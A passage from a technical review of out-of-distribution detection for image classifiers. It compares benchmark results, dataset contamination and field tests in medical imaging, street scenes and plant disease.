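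Their alternative, ViLU, trains a small network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The network receives the representations of the image and the predicted class, along with a summary of the other candidate classes, so it can learn which classes CLIP tends to confuse. It outperformed the softmax baseline on various datasets. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that its method's AUROC was 4% to 23% higher than the next best method's on five datasets. In the same tests, the softmax baseline often beat earlier methods that represent images or texts as probability distributions.

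The comparison slightly favors ViLU because it learns from labeled examples of CLIP's right and wrong answers, while the baseline softmax score needs none. An operator who has such examples for the task has good reason to use them.

*FailSAE* (2026) trains a network to sort CLIP's answers into four groups: correct answers, errors on familiar images, errors caused by outliers, and errors caused by deliberate attacks. An operator could then handle outliers differently from errors on familiar images. But the network learns to recognize outliers from examples, so it may fail on new kinds, as a classifier with an extra class for outliers can.

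## Benchmark comparisons and audits of the benchmarks

In most of the experiments so far, each research group chose its own test data. Zhang and colleagues looked at the test data in more than a hundred recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Some groups had also trained or tuned their detectors on the same outliers they tested on. In response, Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that evaluates about 40 methods on the same tests.

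### The design of OpenOOD

| Familiar images | Near outliers | Far outliers | Auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | 800 ImageNet classes |
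| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | none |

ImageNet-200 has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 photographs from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected photographs. OpenImage-O comes from the OpenImages collection.

Researchers may tune a detector's settings only on a separate set of validation outliers, whose classes do not appear in the test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some auxiliary outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues also dropped two popular test collections, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because obvious artifacts made the images too easy to detect.

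The first three tests used a ResNet-18 trained three times per method, and most of the ImageNet-1K results came from a public ResNet-50. The ImageNet-1K test did not include outlier exposure because it was hard to find auxiliary images that did not overlap with the test outliers.

### Rankings that change with the data

The next table gives the AUROC on near and far outliers for the three softmax-type scores, four other methods and outlier exposure. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score, and ASH removes most of the feature values and simplifies the rest. RotPred trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as what it shows.

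| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Max logit | 87.5% / 91.1% | 81.1% / 79.7% | 82.9% / 91.1% | 76.5% / 89.6% |
| Energy score | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
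| ReAct | 87.1% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 80.4% | 81.9% / 92.3% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
| RotPred | 92.7% / 96.6% | 76.4% / 88.4% | 81.6% / 92.6% | 76.5% / 90.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K, but it is 13 points worse than the MSP on near outliers for CIFAR-10. KNN is the best post-hoc method on those CIFAR-10 outliers but is 5 points worse than the MSP on near outliers for ImageNet-1K.

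The MSP, the max logit and the energy score are within one point of each other on near outliers in all four tests. On far ImageNet-1K outliers, the max logit and the energy score beat the MSP by more than four points. Later methods also improve more on far outliers. ASH, from 2023, beats the MSP, the 2016 baseline, by 10.5 points on far ImageNet-1K outliers but by only 2.2 points on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far outliers.

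Outlier exposure detects near outliers best in all three tests that include it, but it does slightly worse than the MSP of an ordinary classifier on far outliers in the ImageNet-200 test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them, as in the CIFAR tests, where test outliers from Tiny ImageNet resemble auxiliary outliers from 597 ImageNet classes.

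The ranking also depends on the network. For example, ASH and ReAct perform much worse on vision transformers. GradNorm, which uses gradients of the network's last layer, has an AUROC of 54.9% on near CIFAR-10 outliers with the ResNet-18, barely better than chance. Yet Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found it consistently competitive on a vision transformer under stronger shifts, though they measured performance by AURC and AUGRC.

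Changing how a classifier is trained can improve detection more than changing the score. AugMix trains a classifier on blends of randomly distorted copies of each image. On near ImageNet-1K outliers, it raised the AUROC of the MSP from 76.0% to 77.5% and that of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark. The MSP and the max logit remain attractive because ASH and KNN can take far longer to compute, and KNN also has to store the features of the training images.

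### Counting shifted images as familiar

The full-spectrum version of OpenOOD adds covariate-shifted images to the in-distribution test data: corrupted ImageNet photographs, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and a newly collected ImageNet test set. A good detector should accept all of these and still flag the usual outliers.

Most detectors lose more than ten points of AUROC on near outliers in this test. The MSP's AUROC falls from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, has the smallest drop on near outliers, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

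Zhang and colleagues regard these false alarms as harmful because a person would still recognize the objects, but the classifier often doesn't. Its accuracy on the familiar images drops from 76.2% to 54.4% when the shifted ones are included, so it mislabels nearly half of the images that a detector is supposed to accept. Flagging those mislabeled images would help an operator who wants to catch wrong answers, so the full-spectrum score exaggerates the harm to that operator. It does show that the MSP can't distinguish a strange picture of a known object from an unknown object.

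### Outlier exposure on larger tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both fields on the same tests. Outlier exposure was the best training method on the usual small benchmarks. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the MSP's average AUROC on six outlier collections from 93.4% to 98.6%. In four open-set tests, where the unfamiliar classes come from the same or a closely related dataset, the average rose from 88.9% to 93.2%, though AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell by about a point.

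They then trained ResNet-50 networks on larger or more specialized data. They tried two sets of auxiliary outliers, scenes from Places and the 15 million web photographs in YFCC15M. The table gives the AUROC of the max logit. Where it has two figures, the first is for unfamiliar classes that are easy to distinguish from the familiar ones, and the second is for those that are hard to distinguish.

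| Images to flag | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure with scenes | Outlier exposure with web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged ImageNet photographs | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Renditions of ImageNet classes | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| New ImageNet classes | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| New bird species | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| New car models | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
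| New aircraft models | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

The average is 83% for ordinary training, 79% with scenes and 74% with web photographs. (The paper prints 71.5% for the last, which does not match its individual results.)

In the first two rows, Wang and colleagues want a detector to flag damaged photographs and renditions, whereas OpenOOD's full-spectrum test penalizes it for doing so. Outlier exposure's lower scores in those rows could therefore count in its favor under OpenOOD's convention. Training with scenes helped slightly on new ImageNet classes. The clearest failures are on birds, cars and aircraft, and a network can't learn much from scenes about telling one bird species from another.

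To find out why results on the small tests looked so much better, Wang and colleagues searched the training images and auxiliary outliers together for the closest matches to each test outlier. The closest matches were auxiliary outliers in the small tests, but were often training images in the large ones. Detection also got worse as the average distance between test outliers and their nearest auxiliary outliers grew.

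These are only correlations, but another experiment supports the explanation. When Wang and colleagues kept the small tests but replaced the original auxiliary outliers with the web photographs, outlier exposure did worse. The tests were the same size, so scale alone can't explain the difference. Large, varied test data mainly make it harder to find auxiliary outliers that match them.

They also proposed a measure that does not penalize a classifier for labeling shifted images correctly. An accepted image counts as a success if its label is right, and a flagged image counts if it is an outlier that the classifier would have labeled wrongly. With ordinary training, the MSP had a slightly higher success rate, averaged over all thresholds (66.1%), than the max logit (65.8%) or the energy score (65.5%). Outlier exposure with web photographs lowered the MSP's rate to 62.3%.

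### Familiar objects among the outliers

An out-of-distribution test set may contain objects from the in-distribution classes. The NINCO paper took 400 images from each of eleven datasets that researchers had used as outliers for ImageNet-1K. After it removed every image containing an ImageNet-1K object, only 2,715 of the 4,400 images remained.

Familiar objects in an outlier test set can distort a detector's score in either direction. Suppose half of the images labeled as outliers show familiar objects. A detector that perfectly separated familiar objects from unfamiliar ones would accept 95% of that half at the usual threshold, and its AUROC would be only 75%. If all the outlier images also had a different photographic style, a detector that relied on style instead could flag every one of them and reach an AUROC of 100%.

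Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full collections with the cleaned samples using EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each collection. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Collection | Images left out of 400 | Accepted, full collection | Accepted, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
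| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Scenes (Places) | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across all eleven collections, the average rate of missed outliers fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so contamination had almost doubled the apparent rate. Contamination also affects OpenOOD, because SSB-hard, one of its two near collections for ImageNet, lost almost half of its sample. Hendrycks and colleagues found both the MSP and the max logit weak on the collection that the species photographs come from, so contamination may explain part of that result too.

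EVA02-L may still have rejected some of the removed images. These made up 62% of the Places sample. If the network had accepted nearly all images of that kind, it would have accepted more than half of the full collection, but it accepted only a quarter. A familiar object in a street scene is evidently not enough to make the network accept the whole photograph.

### Outliers from the same source

Removing familiar objects still leaves differences in how the photographs look. When Yang and colleagues reduced these differences in ImageNet-OOD, most of the max logit's advantage over the MSP disappeared.

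Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from outliers in the ImageNet-1K validation set itself. An earlier project had checked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators examined each of these using a reverse image search, a language model's description and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 962 images did show an ImageNet class, and they could not agree on 980. The remaining 655, such as a Denison barb labeled "electric ray", make up the dataset.

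The next table compares it with three other collections. Each figure is the share of outliers accepted at the 95% threshold. Except in the last column, the figures are for the best of the 21 detectors.

| Classifier | NINCO | SSB-hard | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 73.1% | 64.1% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 49.9% | 33.5% | 69.0% | 78.3% |
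| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 33.1% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 51.4% | 38.4% | 64.4% | 80.2% |

Switching from a ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cuts the share of missed outliers on NINCO by more than two thirds, but EVA02-L still misses about two thirds of the outliers on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Because Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, its figures have a margin of error of up to four points, which is far too small to explain the gap between the two datasets.

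The difficulty probably has other causes besides the shared source. These images are in the validation set because people once mistook them for ImageNet classes, so they are unusually confusing. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, and a classifier may have learned from them to call a Denison barb an electric ray. The 65% therefore measures how EVA02-L handles very deceptive outliers, and its miss rate on ordinary ones should be lower.

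The table may also contain another artifact. EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B are almost equal on NINCO, but EVA02-L is far ahead on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD. Both of those collections come from ImageNet-21K, and EVA02-L, unlike DINOv3-7B, was trained on ImageNet-21K labels. Part of EVA02-L's lead may come from having already learned the supposedly unfamiliar classes, as in the dispute over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

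Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models like CLIP. With the softmax over the ImageNet class names alone, these models accepted 79.7% of the outliers on average. The researchers then used a language model to name 20 similar things outside the list for each class. Adding these names as alternatives lowered the share to 58.6%, and using the outliers' true names instead lowered it to 13.8%. The models can therefore tell most of these objects apart, but they need names for what else might appear.

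### Detectors that recognize the dataset

Some detectors learn from examples of outliers, and researchers usually check them on other images from the same collection. This check reveals whether a detector has memorized individual images. It doesn't reveal whether the detector has learned to recognize the collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference as follows:

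1. Fit a detector on familiar images and half of one outlier collection, then measure its AUROC on the other half.
2. Fit the same kind of detector on the other outlier collections instead, and measure its AUROC on the same images as before.
3. Subtract the second result from the first to get the inflation.

They did this on the OpenOOD collections with 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks. The unfitted score in the first row below compares an image's distance to the nearest class with how much its distances to all classes vary. The 13 summary numbers in the third row describe an image's distances to the classes without identifying the classes.

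| What the detector learns from outliers | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant, from OpenOOD's validation outliers | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

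On ImageNet, the detector with weights for all the features seems to beat the unfitted score by 9.8 points, but its advantage falls to 2.5 points on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, it seems to be 13.7 points better but is actually 6.1 points worse. The usual practice of choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers does not inflate the results.

Lee and Kang traced the inflation to information about which classes an image resembles. For example, outliers from a texture collection might mostly resemble the ImageNet class "honeycomb". A detector could learn to flag anything close to "honeycomb", which would work on that collection but fail on other outliers, such as unfamiliar fish. To test this, they gave a detector an image's distances to all the classes, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but hides which class each one belongs to. It reduced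 the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100.

For linear detectors they also derived a formula. Let $d'$ be the gap between the average scores of familiar images and outliers, in standard deviations. Then

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{new}} = \lVert \Delta \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\Delta$ points from the average familiar image to the average outlier in the test collection, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and the corresponding direction for the other collections. Lengths and angles are measured on a scale that takes into account how much the images vary in each direction.

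If $\Delta$ has length 2 and the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC on the same collection is 92%. On a new collection, the AUROC is 90% if the other collections lie in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, and 71% if the cosine is 0.4. The average cosines in the ImageNet experiments were 0.91 for inputs that hide the classes and 0.42 for inputs that reveal them. The order of the formula's predictions almost perfectly matched the order of the measured inflation, with a correlation of 0.97.

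The MSP avoids this problem because it has nothing to fit. Lee and Kang did not test outlier exposure, but it could well have the same problem because it adjusts a whole network to a particular set of outliers. That would be consistent with the earlier result in which a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with ImageNet outliers detected nearly all Tiny ImageNet photographs but missed most CIFAR-10 ones.

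### Accuracy and outlier detection

Evidence is mixed on whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting outliers. Li and colleagues found that the MSP's AUROC tended to rise with accuracy across 54 networks. Zhang and colleagues expected better detection from two vision transformers that were about five points more accurate than their ResNet-50, but found no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues found that detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but worsened with it on large ones.

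Networks in such comparisons often differ in design and pretraining as well as accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) removes the difference in design by using 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. It tests each version with 21 detectors on eight outlier collections. The correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was only 0.04. The table shows six of the networks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
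|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| AugMix (blends of distorted copies) | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp (blends of two images) | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix (part of one image pasted into another) | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision's improved recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low correlation combines two opposite trends. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, makes both accuracy and detection worse as the alterations get stronger. Among the more accurate networks, many techniques that further raise accuracy make detection worse. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with TorchVision's recipe of MixUp, CutMix and other techniques, had the second-lowest AUROC.

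This may be partly because these techniques compress the network's features, which leaves less information for a detector. MixUp also trains the network to divide its confidence between two classes. When Wang and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 training, the average AUROC fell from 94.4% to 86.6% for the max logit, 94.5% to 83.5% for the energy score and 93.4% to 87.8% for the MSP, which went from the worst of the three to the best.

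An earlier study, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), also found that different detectors benefit from different training. The MSP did best on a ResNet-50 that was trained to imitate other networks and was more than 80% accurate, so high accuracy doesn't have to harm detection.

Calibration does not reliably predict detection performance either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the correlation between calibration error and average AUROC was −0.17, and adversarially trained networks accounted for almost all of it. Operators who switch to a more accurate classifier should therefore retest the detector, even if the network's design and the detector's formula stay the same.

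### How far to trust a ranking

*One Model, Many Behaviors* also estimates how much each factor contributes to the variation in AUROC. The kind of outlier accounts for 34%, the network for 10% and the detector for 7%. Another 21% depends on the combination of network and detector, and this share rises to 34% when near outliers, on which most detectors do poorly, are excluded. A detector's rank on one network is therefore a weak predictor of its performance on another.

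Small differences in rank can also be due to chance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used statistical tests to group detectors whose ranks did not differ reliably, which is more informative than naming a single winner. They also grouped outlier datasets by distance in CLIP's feature space instead of by judgment. For CIFAR-10, this placed images of house numbers in a middle group, closer to the CIFAR-10 images than textures are, although OpenOOD classifies both as far.

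Rankings are most useful for ruling out detectors that fail even on easy outliers, and for comparing detection scores on the same network and data. They don't show how many outliers a system will miss in use, because that depends on which outliers it receives. Operators can get a better estimate by testing a few promising detectors on their own classifier, using outliers from several sources that they have checked for objects from the classifier's training classes. If a detector is trained on outliers, they can hold out each source in turn and test on it.

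## Tests in medicine, driving and other fields of use

All the field studies discussed here are offline tests, in which researchers run a detector on stored images whose contents they already know. The X-rays, tissue slides, street scenes and leaves they used are closer to real applications than CIFAR-10 is, but none of the studies recorded what a doctor, driver or farmer did after a warning. A study of a system in use would record those responses and also look for mistakes that raised no warning.

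### Softmax scores on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* compares 24 post-hoc detectors on three tasks. One network sorts small crops of tissue slide images into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. Another identifies the instrument in a video frame of gallbladder surgery. The third uses brain MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people.

The near outliers are cells from other human and canine tumors, instruments from other operations, and brain images that come from CT scanners or show strokes or tumors. The far outliers include eye surgery and MRI scans of the heart. The table gives the AUROC for near and far outliers.

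| Score | Tissue cells, near / far | Instruments, near / far | Brain scans, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% / 80.9% | 50.2% / 32.5% | 53.5% / 78.5% |
| Max logit | 56.6% / 83.0% | 40.2% / 34.3% | 49.5% / 69.7% |
| Energy score | 56.9% / 84.5% | 40.2% / 34.3% | 49.4% / 69.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 63.2% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 51.5% | 96.2% / 100% |
| ViM | 62.7% / 84.8% | 81.1% / 55.3% | 98.4% / 100% |
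| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 91.8% / 100% | 97.1% / 98.5% | 99.5% / 100% |

On near outliers, the MSP averages 53%, compared with 76% on near ImageNet-1K outliers. At the threshold that catches 95% of near outliers, it would also flag 92% of familiar images. (The benchmark's definition of FPR95 is ambiguous, but the tissue test has 251 familiar images and its values are multiples of 1/251, so they must be shares of familiar images flagged, not of outliers accepted.)

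In the surgical test, the network could be more confident on unfamiliar frames than on familiar ones. Its mean confidence was 79% when it labeled a familiar frame "grasper" and 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The robotic instruments' features mostly lay near those of the grasper, and the network seems to use that label for instruments that don't clearly belong to another class.

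Detectors that use features did better than those that use logits, the reverse of the usual result on ImageNet. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features form tighter groups. This explanation is plausible but untested. For an operator, the result is mainly a reason not to choose a detector by its rank on everyday photographs.

### Detectors that react to scanners and colors

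The strong result in the last row of the table comes from a detector that combines distances from all layers of the network. Its weights were fitted to examples of familiar images and outliers from the same near-outlier collections as the test images, a practice that Lee and Kang found can inflate results.

It also seems to respond mostly to how an image was made. Its AUROC was about 99% or higher for five groups of tumor cells from different scanners or laboratories, but only 72% and 74% for the two groups with the same scanner, laboratory and staining as the training images. A hospital that kept its scanner but began to see a new tumor type would get the weaker performance.

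In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without pen marks or color charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained them. Most detectors found the marks and charts more easily if their color resembled the lesion's. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

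Feature-based detectors had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colors than for similar ones, and confidence-based detectors had one 1.5 points lower. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. Outlier exposure used CIFAR-10 photographs as its auxiliary outliers.

| Detector | Charts in lesion-like colors | Charts in other colors | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57% | 55% | 69% |
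| Outlier exposure | 70% | 68% | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97% | 95% | 64% |

The Mahalanobis distance detects charts almost perfectly but does worse than the MSP on ink in these colors. These figures are also optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each kind of object. An operator couldn't do that without knowing which objects would appear.

The evidence on red ink is limited because only 22 photographs had red ink alone. Two controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers digitally recolored the charts, and detection again tended to be better for lesion-like colors. In the other, they trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the researchers darkened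 the hearts in the training images, it detected dark squares better.

The proposed explanation is that changes in color tend to lie along high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to. Removing the five most color-sensitive directions reduced the gap for several detectors. Training on randomly recolored photographs was less reliable, and strong recoloring lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

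### Passing cases to a pathologist

TRUECAM is a system for distinguishing two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on tissue slides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, describe three parts:

- a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, so that unfamiliar tissue stays apart from familiar tissue
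- a filter that removes ambiguous regions of a slide
- conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one

A standard form of conformal prediction starts with patients whose diagnoses are known, for example 99 of them, and notes the probability that the network gave to each correct diagnosis. To include the correct diagnosis for at least 95% of new patients, it sets a cutoff at the fifth-lowest of these probabilities and keeps every diagnosis that reaches it. If the cutoff is 30%, a new patient with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets one diagnosis. A patient with 60% and 40% gets both, so the system abstains and passes the case to a pathologist.

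With an Inception-v3 network and a target of 95%, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and reduced the number of misdiagnosed patients from 14 to fewer than 4.

The guarantee assumes that new patients resemble the earlier ones. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 47.8% of patients. This is close to the expected 47.5%, which is 95% of the half of patients for whom a right answer was available.

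TRUECAM therefore screens for outliers first. For the Inception-v3 network, its best outlier score averaged the MSP over parts of the slide and had an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 87.6% for the same kind of score on an ordinary network. Much of the improvement came from removing ambiguous regions, because the new network reached only 89.8% without this step. But catching 99% of the outliers also meant rejecting 39% of the lung cancer cases. To allow for outliers that get through, TRUECAM widens its prediction sets, so it abstains more often as outliers become more common.

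A later version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) reports that this version also works for breast, brain and kidney cancers, and describes the tests as computational experiments. The 15 abstentions are therefore cases that would have gone to a pathologist in practice. The experiments don't show how many of them a pathologist would have diagnosed correctly, or how much work they would have caused.

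### Unknown objects on the road

A car's object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives the box a class. If it treats a fallen crate as background, there is no box, so there is no MSP to check. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, address this by training the detector to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects too:

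1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gave 90 classes.
2. Use an image generator to paint them into real street scenes, either on the open road or in place of familiar objects.
3. Check each painted object with a second detector that can search for things described in words. Correct its box, and undo the edit if the generator has merely painted another car.
4. Train the street detector on the results, with one additional class for all unusual objects.

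Despite the name, this is closer to the extra class discussed earlier than to outlier exposure with a uniform target. The next table shows results on real unknown objects. The ordinary detector recognizes only familiar classes, and every box it draws in the test counts as an alarm. VOS synthesizes outlier features.

| Test scenes | Detector | Objects found | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
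| RoadObstacle | ordinary | 142 | 415 | 144 |
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 | 541 | 17 |
| RoadObstacle | painted outliers | 474 | 83 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | ordinary | 445 | 286 | 6,772 |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 | 440 | 2,359 |
| RoadAnomaly | painted outliers | 419 | 312 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | ordinary | 553 | 1,375 | 3,932 |
| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 | 1,594 | 921 |
| LostAndFound | painted outliers | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 |

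Painted outliers help a lot, but the best detector still misses 15% of the objects, and half of its alarms are false. On RoadAnomaly, which has web photographs from unusual viewpoints and dense groups such as flocks of sheep, it misses 43%. These scenes contain far more unknown objects than an ordinary drive, so an even larger share of alarms would be false in normal traffic.

On a public benchmark that also measures how accurately the boxes fit, the best versions of the method scored 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier method scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%, respectively.

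The detector doesn't seem to need examples of the exact test objects in advance. Twenty of the 90 painted classes also occur in the tests, and removing them lowered one detector's scores by at most 1.5 points. For a second detector, removing 20 classes that don't occur in the tests lowered scores slightly more than removing the 20 that do, on two of the three tests. This suggests that the variety of the painted classes matters more than their overlap with the tests, as in the early outlier exposure experiments.

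Average performance on familiar objects fell by two points, with a loss of 3.5 points for bicycles and 1.2 for cars. Ilyas and colleagues attribute most of the loss to classes that were already rare and then lost some of their examples to painted objects. Painting objects only on open road might avoid part of this loss.

### Outlier training on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares several of the main methods on a practical task, classifying apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The auxiliary outliers are 1,600 photographs of other things. The table gives accuracy on leaves, averaged over the five classes, and AUROC for three kinds of outlier.

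| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score, no outliers | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Five separate yes/no outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The MSP could not separate cars from diseased leaves, although the two look nothing alike to a person. For flowers, the paper gives the MSP's AUROC as 41.5% in one part and 58% in another. These figures add up to almost 100%, so one calculation may have reversed the ranking. The score is of little use either way. The paper's table shows almost no improvement from the energy score without outlier training, although the paper calls the improvement meaningful.

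Using separate yes/no outputs requires no outliers at all. Unlike softmax values, these outputs can all be low at once.

The paper treats the extra-class network as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 images and the same outlier labels. Those two methods start from a trained leaf classifier and the extra-class network doesn't, so the comparison doesn't show which training target is best. The comparison also includes no new leaf disease, which would probably be harder to detect than a flower and matter more to a grower.

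Training with outlier exposure from the start did not converge reliably on this small dataset. When the weight on the outliers and the learning rate were both too high, the network gave nearly uniform predictions for leaves as well as outliers.

WOODS, another method in the study, learns from an unlabeled mixture of leaves and outliers, like one a system might collect in use. It reached 76% to 87% AUROC and 91.6% accuracy. However, about half of the mixture was outliers, and a real collection might contain very few.

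### When outliers are rare

*OpenMIBOOD*'s surgical test has about 59 times as many shifted and unfamiliar images as familiar ones, on average per collection. *OpenMIBOOD* points out that in a clinic, most images are familiar and outliers are rare. At the same error rates, a larger share of the images a detector flags would therefore be false alarms in a clinic than in the test.

In 2018, outlier exposure for CIFAR-10 caught 95% of outliers while falsely flagging 9.5% of familiar inputs, averaged over its test outliers. At these rates, a detector given 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers, would catch 95 outliers and falsely flag about 9,490 familiar inputs.

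| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar inputs | about 9,490 | about 90,410 | 99,900 |

The system raises about 9,585 alarms, and only 1% of them are outliers. If checking each alarm takes a minute, someone has to spend 160 hours to find 95 outliers.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers, the detector catches a share $t$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of familiar inputs, the share of alarms that are outliers is

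$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The false alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 9.5% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be outliers. Raising the catch rate would make little difference, because catching every outlier would add only five more. TRUECAM's strictest setting, which rejects 39% of familiar cases, would produce about 39,000 false alarms to find 99 outliers.

Some false alarms are useful because they flag familiar inputs that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier mislabels 5% of familiar inputs and the detector flags half of those, about 2,500 of the 9,490 false alarms prevent a mistake. Most alarms would still be for inputs that the classifier labeled correctly.

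Rarity also makes misses hard to measure. An operator can check the flagged inputs and count the outliers, but the five that got through are among more than 90,000 accepted inputs. A random check of 1,000 accepted inputs would have about a 5% chance of finding even one, so finding none would be weak evidence that the detector catches most outliers.

### Setting and maintaining a threshold

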